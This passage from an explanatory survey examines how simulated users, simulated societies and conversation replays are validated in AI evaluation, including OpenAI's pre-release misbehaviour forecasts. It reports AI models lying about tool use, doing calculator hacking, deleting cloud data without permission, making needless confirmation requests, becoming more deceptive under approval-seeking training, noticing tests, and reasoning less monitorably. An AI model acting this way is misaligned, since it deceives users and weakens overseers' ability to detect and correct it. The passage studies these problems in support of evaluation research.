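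100 × 2 × smaller rate / (simulated rate + human rate)

For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 100 × 2 × 1.0/30.0, or about 7. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, which gives 48.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulators tended to give the agent everything it needed at the start, and when something went wrong they were more likely to politely try another approach than to complain. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored 47 to 67, below the best general models.

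An overall score is little help in judging whether a simulator can support a particular conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88 for its reactions to problems but only 45 for style, and which score matters depends on the test. The behaviour scores also compare averages. If every simulated customer were polite in 15% of messages, the simulator would score as a match for a population in which a few people are always polite and most never are.

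The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers. The 77.8% is partly luck, because it is the highest of many results, but the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". Using several simulators wouldn't solve this, because most of them overstate the agent's success rate.

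Even when people replace the simulated customers, the scoring can still be unreliable. τ-bench counts a success when the database ends up in the expected state. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Language model ratings of the service are no more reliable. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the rating scale.

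Seshadri and colleagues (2026) had earlier compared simulated users with real users from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports that they found the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulators made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct the results. The errors were also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for those of Standard American English.

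Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic simulated user by rewriting its instructions in light of their findings, and tested the new instructions on 50 tasks. Some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its error in predicting the agent's success grew. They describe this as a small first attempt. As with any calibration that matches a few chosen outputs, other outputs may become less realistic.

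The errors may cancel for some purposes, such as comparing agents. If simulated customers make two agents look better than they are by the same amount, a developer can still tell which is better. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing agents broadly with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Their study can't show how often the ranking would hold, because almost all of it used one agent.

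In a safety test, having too few angry simulated users could matter more than the simulation's average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations with angry users and 1% of the rest. If 10% of real users get angry but only 1% of simulated ones do, the model fails in 2.9% of real conversations and about 1.2% of simulated ones. A developer could measure how often real users get angry from a sample of actual conversations.

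### How researchers validate simulated societies

Errors like these involve one user talking to one agent. In a simulated society, agents also react to each other's errors.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of societies made of language models, which they found through earlier surveys and a database search in March 2025. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking whether the behaviour seemed believable or resembled a known social pattern, and another seven relied mainly on it. In some studies the researchers themselves judged the behaviour, in others online workers did, and in several a language model judged whether it was humanlike.

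Most of the studies ran their simulation only once, which gives a single observation no matter how many agents were simulated. None of the studies carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary, largely because these simulations cost far more to run than rule-based ones.

Critics of agent-based models complained about weak validation long before language models existed. Modellers often chose their agents' rules by intuition. Larooij and Törnberg think language models may make the validation problem worse. A reader can check the rules of a rule-based simulation such as Eicher's, but nobody can inspect a language model in the same way to find out why its agent shared a rumour. Language models also tend to portray social groups as stereotypes, and may give an agent memories of events that never happened to it.

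Another danger is that the model's training data may include the outcome being simulated. One of the 35 studies had language models play countries in historical wars, then compared the simulated alliances and declarations of war with the real ones. A model trained on accounts of a war could reproduce its alliances from memory, so a good match would be weak evidence that the simulation captures how wars start. The researchers also compared versions that revealed and concealed the countries' identities, which is the right kind of check for this problem.

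Simple agent-based models can be useful without being realistic. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model, a few rules are enough to show how segregation can arise, and anyone can follow the reasoning. Larooij and Törnberg argue that language-model societies lack this advantage because their agents are too complicated to explain anything, and that these societies so far lack the calibration that would justify the complexity.

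However, in a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments with about 105,000 participants, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. That is a high correlation, but it doesn't show that the predicted effects were the right size, because a model that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation. The experiments also measured how individuals responded to a survey, whereas a society simulation has to reproduce how people respond to each other over many rounds. One of the reviewed studies tested this on Reddit's "herd effect", in which an early like or dislike influences later votes. The simulated users reproduced the effect, but it was stronger than in people.

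### The same debate with six models

To test how much the choice of language model matters, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte ran the same debate with six models in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026). In each run, ten agents, all played by the same model, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round they answered six survey questions, which placed them on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). "Alignment" here means only that an agent keeps the opinion its persona gave it.

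In a control, the agents answered the survey 20 times without any discussion. The table gives the standard deviation of opinions at the end, which started at 0.47 and would be zero if everyone agreed. Some of the control figures follow by subtraction from the reported differences:

| Model playing all ten agents | With discussion | Survey only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
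| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

A researcher who used only GPT-4.1 would conclude that discussion brings opinions closer together, since they spread apart without it. With Claude Opus 5, opinions converged just as much without discussion. With Claude Sonnet 5, discussion seems to have made opinions converge less, although a difference of 0.09 is small for so few runs. Without the control runs, in which nobody talked, all six models would have seemed to show that discussion reduces disagreement.

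The contrast was greater when five agents firmly supported subsidies and five firmly opposed them. GPT-4.1's agents stayed in two camps, with a final spread of 0.75. Claude Opus 5's agents converged to a spread of 0.18, and only 60% ended on the side they started on. In the control, every agent stayed on its side in all five models tested, so in this case the discussion caused the change.

Each of these results comes from three to five runs, which is too few to estimate a small effect. But the gap between 0.75 and 0.18 is many times larger than the variation between runs that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report. When they repeated the debate on a second issue, the four-day working week, the models ranked in a similar order, but the differences between them were smaller, with final spreads between 0.11 and 0.25.

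The study had no human participants, so it can't show which model behaves most like a group of people, or whether any of them does. Researchers could test this fairly easily by putting several groups of ten people through the same 20 rounds. Until someone does, a result from a society simulated with one model is evidence about that model, and researchers who want to draw conclusions about society should at least check whether the result holds with other models.

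### Moloch's Bargain

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) uses simulated people to argue that training language models to win customers, votes or attention makes the models less honest, even when they are instructed to be truthful.

El and Zou trained two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers with different personas, each of whom chose a version, and the model was trained on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories, and used GPT-4o to check each message for problems such as false claims.

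Their abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that the trained Llama model beat the untrained one in 56.3% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. The second means that the share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in 1,024. The two figures also come from different training methods. The abstract's election figures come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the increase in disinformation from Qwen.

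A rise of three pitches is only about half a standard error, so it could easily be chance. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media, where the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about four standard errors. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

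The simulated readers supply the pressure in this experiment. They decide which messages the models learn from, so if real people would choose differently, the models might learn something else. El and Zou tested this in part by replacing the readers' biographies with demographic profiles, such as age, education and income. These are the average changes across both models and both training methods, relative to the untrained models:

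| Problem in the messages | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism in campaign statements | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Two of the five increases disappeared. The last one shrank to 9.2% and came from a single case, Qwen with the second training method, while the other three cases showed decreases. El and Zou acknowledge that disinformation and unsafe encouragement depend on how they specify the audience. They didn't change the language model that simulated the audience, and the debates about electric cars suggest that the choice of model could matter at least as much.

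In one test with people, participants compared sales pitches from the Llama model before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the 55.9% from simulated buyers. This is good evidence that, for this model and task, training on simulated preferences also makes pitches more attractive to people.

The trained model's gain isn't evidence that people reward deception. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of its pitches as misleading, so nearly all of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. To test whether people reward deception, researchers could show them pairs of pitches that differ only in one false claim, such as the silicone material that one trained model invented for a watch case. Real competition would push models towards lying if people chose the false version more often, and away from it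 if they looked up the product and punished the lie, a possibility El and Zou mention. A stronger test would train one copy of a model on people's choices and another on simulated ones, then compare how often each makes false claims. A third copy, trained on messages picked at random, would show how much of the change comes from the extra training alone.

El and Zou also suggest that human preferences may matter less in future, because AI assistants will do the shopping. A simulated buyer would then be much closer to the target system. But a real shopping assistant would have instructions to compare specifications and prices, while the simulated buyers had a persona and two pitches. In that case, the simulation would need to be checked against real shopping assistants instead of people.

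### A simulated market for AI tests

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when organisations that publish AI benchmarks keep their questions secret. Secrecy is meant to stop companies from training their models to do well on the test without making them more useful. The simulation runs for 40 simulated months and includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers.

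Language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders, and make decisions such as how much a company spends on safety. The consumers follow rules. Each consumer group has a fixed set of needs, and its satisfaction depends on how well a product's true abilities meet them. The main outcome is the gap between a product's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs best match that benchmark.

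When Dave and colleagues made all the questions secret, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened on three. This happened because their secret questions test a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. Suppose a product scores 0.8 on reasoning and 0.6 on medical knowledge. A public medical test that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35% would score it 0.67. A secret version that weights them at 45% and 55% would score it 0.71, although the product is no more useful to doctors. The score would fall for a product that was stronger in knowledge than in reasoning.

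The language models contribute little to this result. Dave and colleagues replaced them with simple rules and ran the simulation 50 times per setting. The direction of change was the same as with the language models on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. In those runs, the different weights directly accounted for at least 93% of the change in the gap. When the secret questions had the same weights as the public ones, each benchmark's gap widened in only 40% to 70% of runs, with no stable pattern.

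Dave and colleagues claim patterns rather than precise figures, and say that the simulation "predicts no real market". Their general finding is that secrecy can widen the gap when it shifts credit towards skills that companies already have. This is sound because it is close to arithmetic, but it is much less certain which benchmarks are affected. Dave and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and in the runs with simple rules, the gap stopped widening for two of the three benchmarks once the opening set of tests included one on specialist knowledge. When they counted only consumers who care most about safety, the effect changed direction for four of the 13 benchmarks.

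Researchers could therefore begin a human check with the consumers, by asking doctors who use several AI products how satisfied they are and seeing whether a public or a secret medical benchmark matches their answers better. They would also need to test whether real secret questions reward different skills from public ones, which Dave and colleagues did not do.

The same simulation can address other questions whose answers could depend on whether language models make realistic executives, though this hardly matters for the result about secrecy. In a small comparison, Dave and colleagues found that when an evaluator sold companies extra attempts at its tests, the effect on how far a few companies dominated the market was in opposite directions with language models and with simple rules. Anyone relying on either result would first want to give the same monthly briefings to people who set budgets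 at AI companies and see which version their decisions resemble.

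## Replaying real conversations and checking the forecast after release

Simulated customers distort a test partly because a language model writes the customer's half of the conversation. In a replay, real people have already written that half. Williams and colleagues could also check their forecasts against what the new models did after release.

### Five steps from old conversations to a checked forecast

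Suppose a company has already released one model and is about to replace it with a new one. The method then works like this:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
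4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions that a grading model will follow for each one. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader follows the same instructions on a sample of the new model's real replies.

The fifth step lets the researchers check whether they missed a kind of misbehaviour, whether each known kind rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual rates. The simulation stops after one reply because the real user's next message was a response to the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

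The data cover four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. About 700,000 conversations come from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of the others. The four releases yield only three forecasts, because GPT-5 has no predecessor in the data. The researchers froze the GPT-5.4 forecast after the release but before they looked at the outcomes, and worked out the other two in retrospect.

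All the conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and from other companies' software. The target system is therefore ChatGPT as these people use it, and the forecasts don't cover the same model working as an agent inside another company.

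For each release, GPT-5 Thinking graded replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or stating something as fact when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is false.

### Rises and falls

OpenAI's existing forecasting tool was a set of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covered nine of the content categories, so there were 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of these, the change was large (the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5). Replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes correctly, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts.

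Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties, all on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts and so the scores couldn't change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. Being unable to detect a change is a real weakness in a test, but the two methods disagreed on only two of those ten cases. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing.

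Williams and colleagues predicted whether a rate would rise or fall by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. The simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but an error that affects both simulations in the same way largely cancels out when the two are compared.

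### How close the rates were

The cancellation doesn't help with forecasting the rate itself. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
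| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the forecast was off by only 4% even though lying about tools more than tripled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post that accompanied the study, reports a median error across all forecasts of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For harmful content, eight of the 11 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low, which is the unsafe direction.

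Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker validation than it appears, because most of the correlation comes from the wide differences between categories. Fabricated facts, for example, are far more common than extremism in every model, and a forecaster who knew only such differences would score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

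The study's main hypothesis was that replay would do better than this assumption of no change. The results don't support it. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p against the share k of real replies that the grader flagged:

score = −[k × ln(p) + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when p equals k. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and a one-sided test of whether it was better gave a p-value of 0.66.

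Three categories largely decided that result. Replay lost heavily on fabricated facts and won by almost as much on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for nearly 90% of the net deficit across all 20 categories. Common misbehaviour dominates this kind of score. A 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts hurt replay's score about 40 times as much as a 3.5-fold error on extremism. A test that depends so much on a few categories can easily miss a real advantage, so the p-value isn't evidence that replay is useless.

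A second hypothesis, that replay would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts, had more support. Replay was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers had corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory.

### Which forecasts to trust

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did best where it mattered most, in the categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay beat the assumption of no change in eight of those 11 categories and in three of the other nine.

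Part of this pattern is automatic, because assuming no change must work badly when the change was large and well when it was small. A developer also can't use this pattern before release, because nobody yet knows which categories will change. The developer does know which forecasts differ a lot from the old model's real rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was closer than the assumption of no change in four of them. With a cut-off of 1.3, replay was closer in 7 of 12. So when replay predicted a large change in a rate, it did about as well as assuming no change.

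The remedy is to compare two simulations, as the study did for directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later family of models, makes its forecasts this way. For example, it predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent its work about 30% less. The card calls a change significant at a p-value of 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. With 20 categories, that threshold could produce about two false positives even if nothing had changed.

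### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do a calculation while behaving as though it had searched the web. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 came from only about three cases that the grader found in 200,000 simulated replies. At the real rate, it would have found about 70, so chance can't explain the error.

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own users' conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

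forecast / real rate = (replay of old conversations / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / real rate)

The first factor compares the same model in the same environment, so only the conversations differ. In the second, the model and its users match the real ones, so only the environment differs.

If the environment had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this.

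The calculator hacking forecast depended on how a browser tool behaved, which the text of a conversation doesn't capture. To improve a replay, a developer should probably work on the tools and serving software before collecting more conversations.

Changes in usage contributed little here but may contribute more in other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. If a new model gains the ability to manage someone's bank account, people will ask it for things that appear in none of the old conversations. Rates of misbehaviour also often changed more within a single release than between one release and the next, though OpenAI was adjusting its system prompts during those weeks. According to the study, using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

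Developers can measure the environment's share of the error before a release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known real rates. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for harmful content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were not.

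### The same grader on both sides

Both the forecast and the real rate are based on what a grading model flagged. If the grader misses half of all cases, it halves both numbers, and they still agree. The comparison after release therefore shows only whether the forecast predicted the grader's verdicts. People have to read transcripts to check whether those verdicts are right. OpenAI had validated the graders for its earlier safety reports, although the GPT-5.6 card says the grader for fabricated facts is known to have lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms.

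False alarms can also make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones. The grader will flag about 110 replies in total. If the new model misbehaves three times as often, the grader will flag about 130, only 18% more, so a forecast of no change would look close to correct.

For the dishonesty categories, the grader also reads the model's reasoning, because a false statement is a lie only if the model had reason to know better. This works as long as the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

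There are already signs of this problem. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Astra's system card, OpenAI also reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, meaning that a monitor can infer less about its behaviour from its reasoning. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

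### Whether models notice the replay

Models often suspect that a staged scenario is a test, and they should suspect this much less when real conversations are replayed. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will grade or monitor it.

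| | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% to 100% | 98.89% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20% to 26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% to 76.03% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

Replay is far closer to real use than any of the tests. The separate copy seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misjudged often involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

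Replay still differs from real use. The second row corresponds to about 54 real replies and 21 replayed ones, out of roughly 300,000 each, a gap too large to be chance. A reply under the forum post announcing Williams and colleagues' study suggests that models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, and that this may happen less often in a replay without simulated tools. If so, replay may also miss any misbehaviour that such surprises provoke.

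The check also used the easiest case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. A model that could recognise its own style might detect that it didn't write them, and nobody has yet reported whether this makes it suspicious.

### Simulated tools

Coding agents are much harder to replay than chats, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Recreating every outside system exactly as it was is close to impossible, and the live ones are off limits to an unreleased model, so Williams and colleagues had a language model play the tools. They gave it four aids:

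- the original session, so that it can answer the same command in the same way, including any errors
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands
- a searchable collection of real tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

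That result shows only that this judge couldn't tell the simulated and real versions apart. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the judge and the simulator, and the same model played the tools and judged them. In the later test for the GPT-5.6 card, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated version won 42% of the time. A simulation can also fool a judge and still produce the wrong failure rates. More relevant evidence is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

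The simulator can use the original session as a guide to what would have happened only as long as the new model does much the same as the old one. If the new model tries something its predecessor never did, such as searching for a colleague's password, the simulator has to make up what happens next, and these sessions matter most for safety.

Even so, before GPT-5.6 Sol's general release, the method indicated that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI then monitored its own staff's sessions and found increases of similar size. The match is encouraging, but the simulation was not a clean forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure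 it*, many of the card's observations about Sol's misbehaviour came from this method.

### Failures that are rare or new

OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. By the rule of three, finding none in 200,000 would only show that the rate was below about 1 in 67,000.

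The study's third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would not show any previously unlisted kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 or more. The audit of 700,000 real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

The threshold comes from assuming that the audit always detects a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would be expected to occur 20 times, and the chance of it occurring fewer than ten times is 0.5%. Williams and colleagues also assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of behaviour, so the chance of missing any of them is at most 5%.

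There is little evidence for the first assumption. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, but that was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study. Planting ten replies of an unfamiliar kind among the 700,000 would test the assumption better. The threshold is also high for a popular product. In a service that gives 100 million replies a day, a new behaviour just below the threshold would occur nearly 2,900 times a day.

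For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and only in conversations about dangerous germs, which make up 1 in 1,000. The failure rate in those conversations is 1 in 10,000, so a million replays of them would contain about 100 cases. But researchers have to know which kinds of conversation could produce the failure. If it came from an innocent request for help with a spreadsheet, the heavier sampling would make them less likely to find it. Reweighting old conversations also can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool or permission the old model never had.

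### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has the conversations behind these forecasts. To find out how well others could forecast without them, the company repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

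When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to make their forecasts, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. For the misalignment categories, the average error was 2.5 when the grader could see the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, though this difference could be due to chance.

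Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat conversations brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although nobody in 2023 could have written them with that behavior in mind. Forecasts were much worse for the six categories most closely tied to agents, where the average error was about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure.

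Because of these margins, an auditor who replays public conversations can expose a gross understatement of the real misbehaviour rate, but not a moderate one. Suppose the auditor finds 20 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 WildChat replies, while the company claims a real rate of 5 per 100,000. The figures differ by a factor of four, which is well within the usual error, so the auditor can't dispute the claim. A claimed rate of 1 per 100,000 would be harder to believe, because the figures would then differ by a factor of 20.

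Replaying real conversations may be more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the answers. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the Petri audit, the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary chats predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead mostly reflect everyday faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this doesn't rule out that bias.

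Outsiders know how accurate WildChat is only because OpenAI compared it with private data, and that comparison covers only OpenAI's models. The error could be larger or smaller for another company's model, and nobody outside that company can find out.

OpenAI's record of checking its forecasts is also still short. It estimated rates for GPT-5.5 before release too, but by the time of the GPT-5.6 card it had changed its simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with the real rates. It said it would prioritize such comparisons in future cards. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a working copy of the old simulation and graders until it has measured the real rates.

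No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Another AI company could attempt one with its own users' conversations. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's data could choose the sample of real conversations and grade it with a different company's model, which would also test the original graders.

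## Fixing hypotheses and analyses before the runs

OpenAI can say how far off its replay forecasts were because it wrote them down before looking at the results. Most simulation researchers keep no such record, although they have more chances than other researchers to pick a flattering result. A psychologist has to recruit more people to repeat an experiment under slightly different conditions, but a researcher with a rule-based simulation can change one number and run the program again without telling anyone about the earlier version.

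The author also chooses the parameter ranges, the scenarios, the measure of success and the random seed, and any of these choices can bias the result. Suppose the safety scores of networks trained with one recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who trains ten networks and reports only the best will, on average, overstate the recipe's score by about 7.7 points. Someone who keeps adding runs until a difference becomes significant will too often report a difference that doesn't exist.

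Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, describe a less obvious version of this last problem. If a researcher repeats a disappointing study with more runs but keeps the same seed, the program reproduces the old runs and adds new ones, so what looks like a second study partly repeats the first. They stress that researchers rarely do such things with bad intentions, because people are good at finding reasonable justifications for choices that favour the results they hoped to see.

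Preregistration, a dated record of the hypotheses and analyses made before anyone sees the results, is the usual remedy.

### How a useless method came out ahead

Pawel and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a statistical method they invented themselves, AINET, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a patient has a disease. It modifies the elastic net, an established form of regression that shrinks the weights of less useful variables. AINET uses another method, a random forest, to decide how much to shrink each weight. They had no reason to expect it to predict better than the elastic net, although the design sounds sensible.

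The registered plan was to compare AINET with four established methods under 128 combinations of conditions, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net, and ordinary logistic regression beat AINET in most conditions.

Then they made three changes:

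1. They altered the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one of them had a nonlinear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few cases of the disease for each variable.
2. They dropped the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still had little or no advantage over it.
3. They reported only the conditions with few cases per variable, since AINET didn't always win in the others.

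A method that had tied with one rival and mostly lost to another now looked like an improvement on established methods. Every number in the final version was a correct result of the program. The intervals included a correction for multiple comparisons within each condition, but not for the search for favourable conditions. More runs would only have made the misleading result more precise.

A careful reviewer might have asked about the missing elastic net. But Pawel and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't know that the author switched to a different measure of success unless there is a plan to compare with the paper.

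Bad simulation studies can influence research for a long time. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that recommended at least ten events (such as cases of a disease) for each variable in a logistic regression. Other researchers cited this rule more than 8,000 times, but later work failed to replicate the study behind it. Siepe and colleagues also reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from psychology journals. Only 8% justified the number of runs, 77% didn't report the uncertainty from the limited number of runs, and 64% didn't share their code. Methods Blog's *Improving Reporting Standards For Simulation Studies* (2024) reports similar weaknesses in 100 studies from ecology and evolution.

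### A plan in five parts

The most widely used scheme for planning such studies comes from Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*. Its five parts form the acronym ADEMP:

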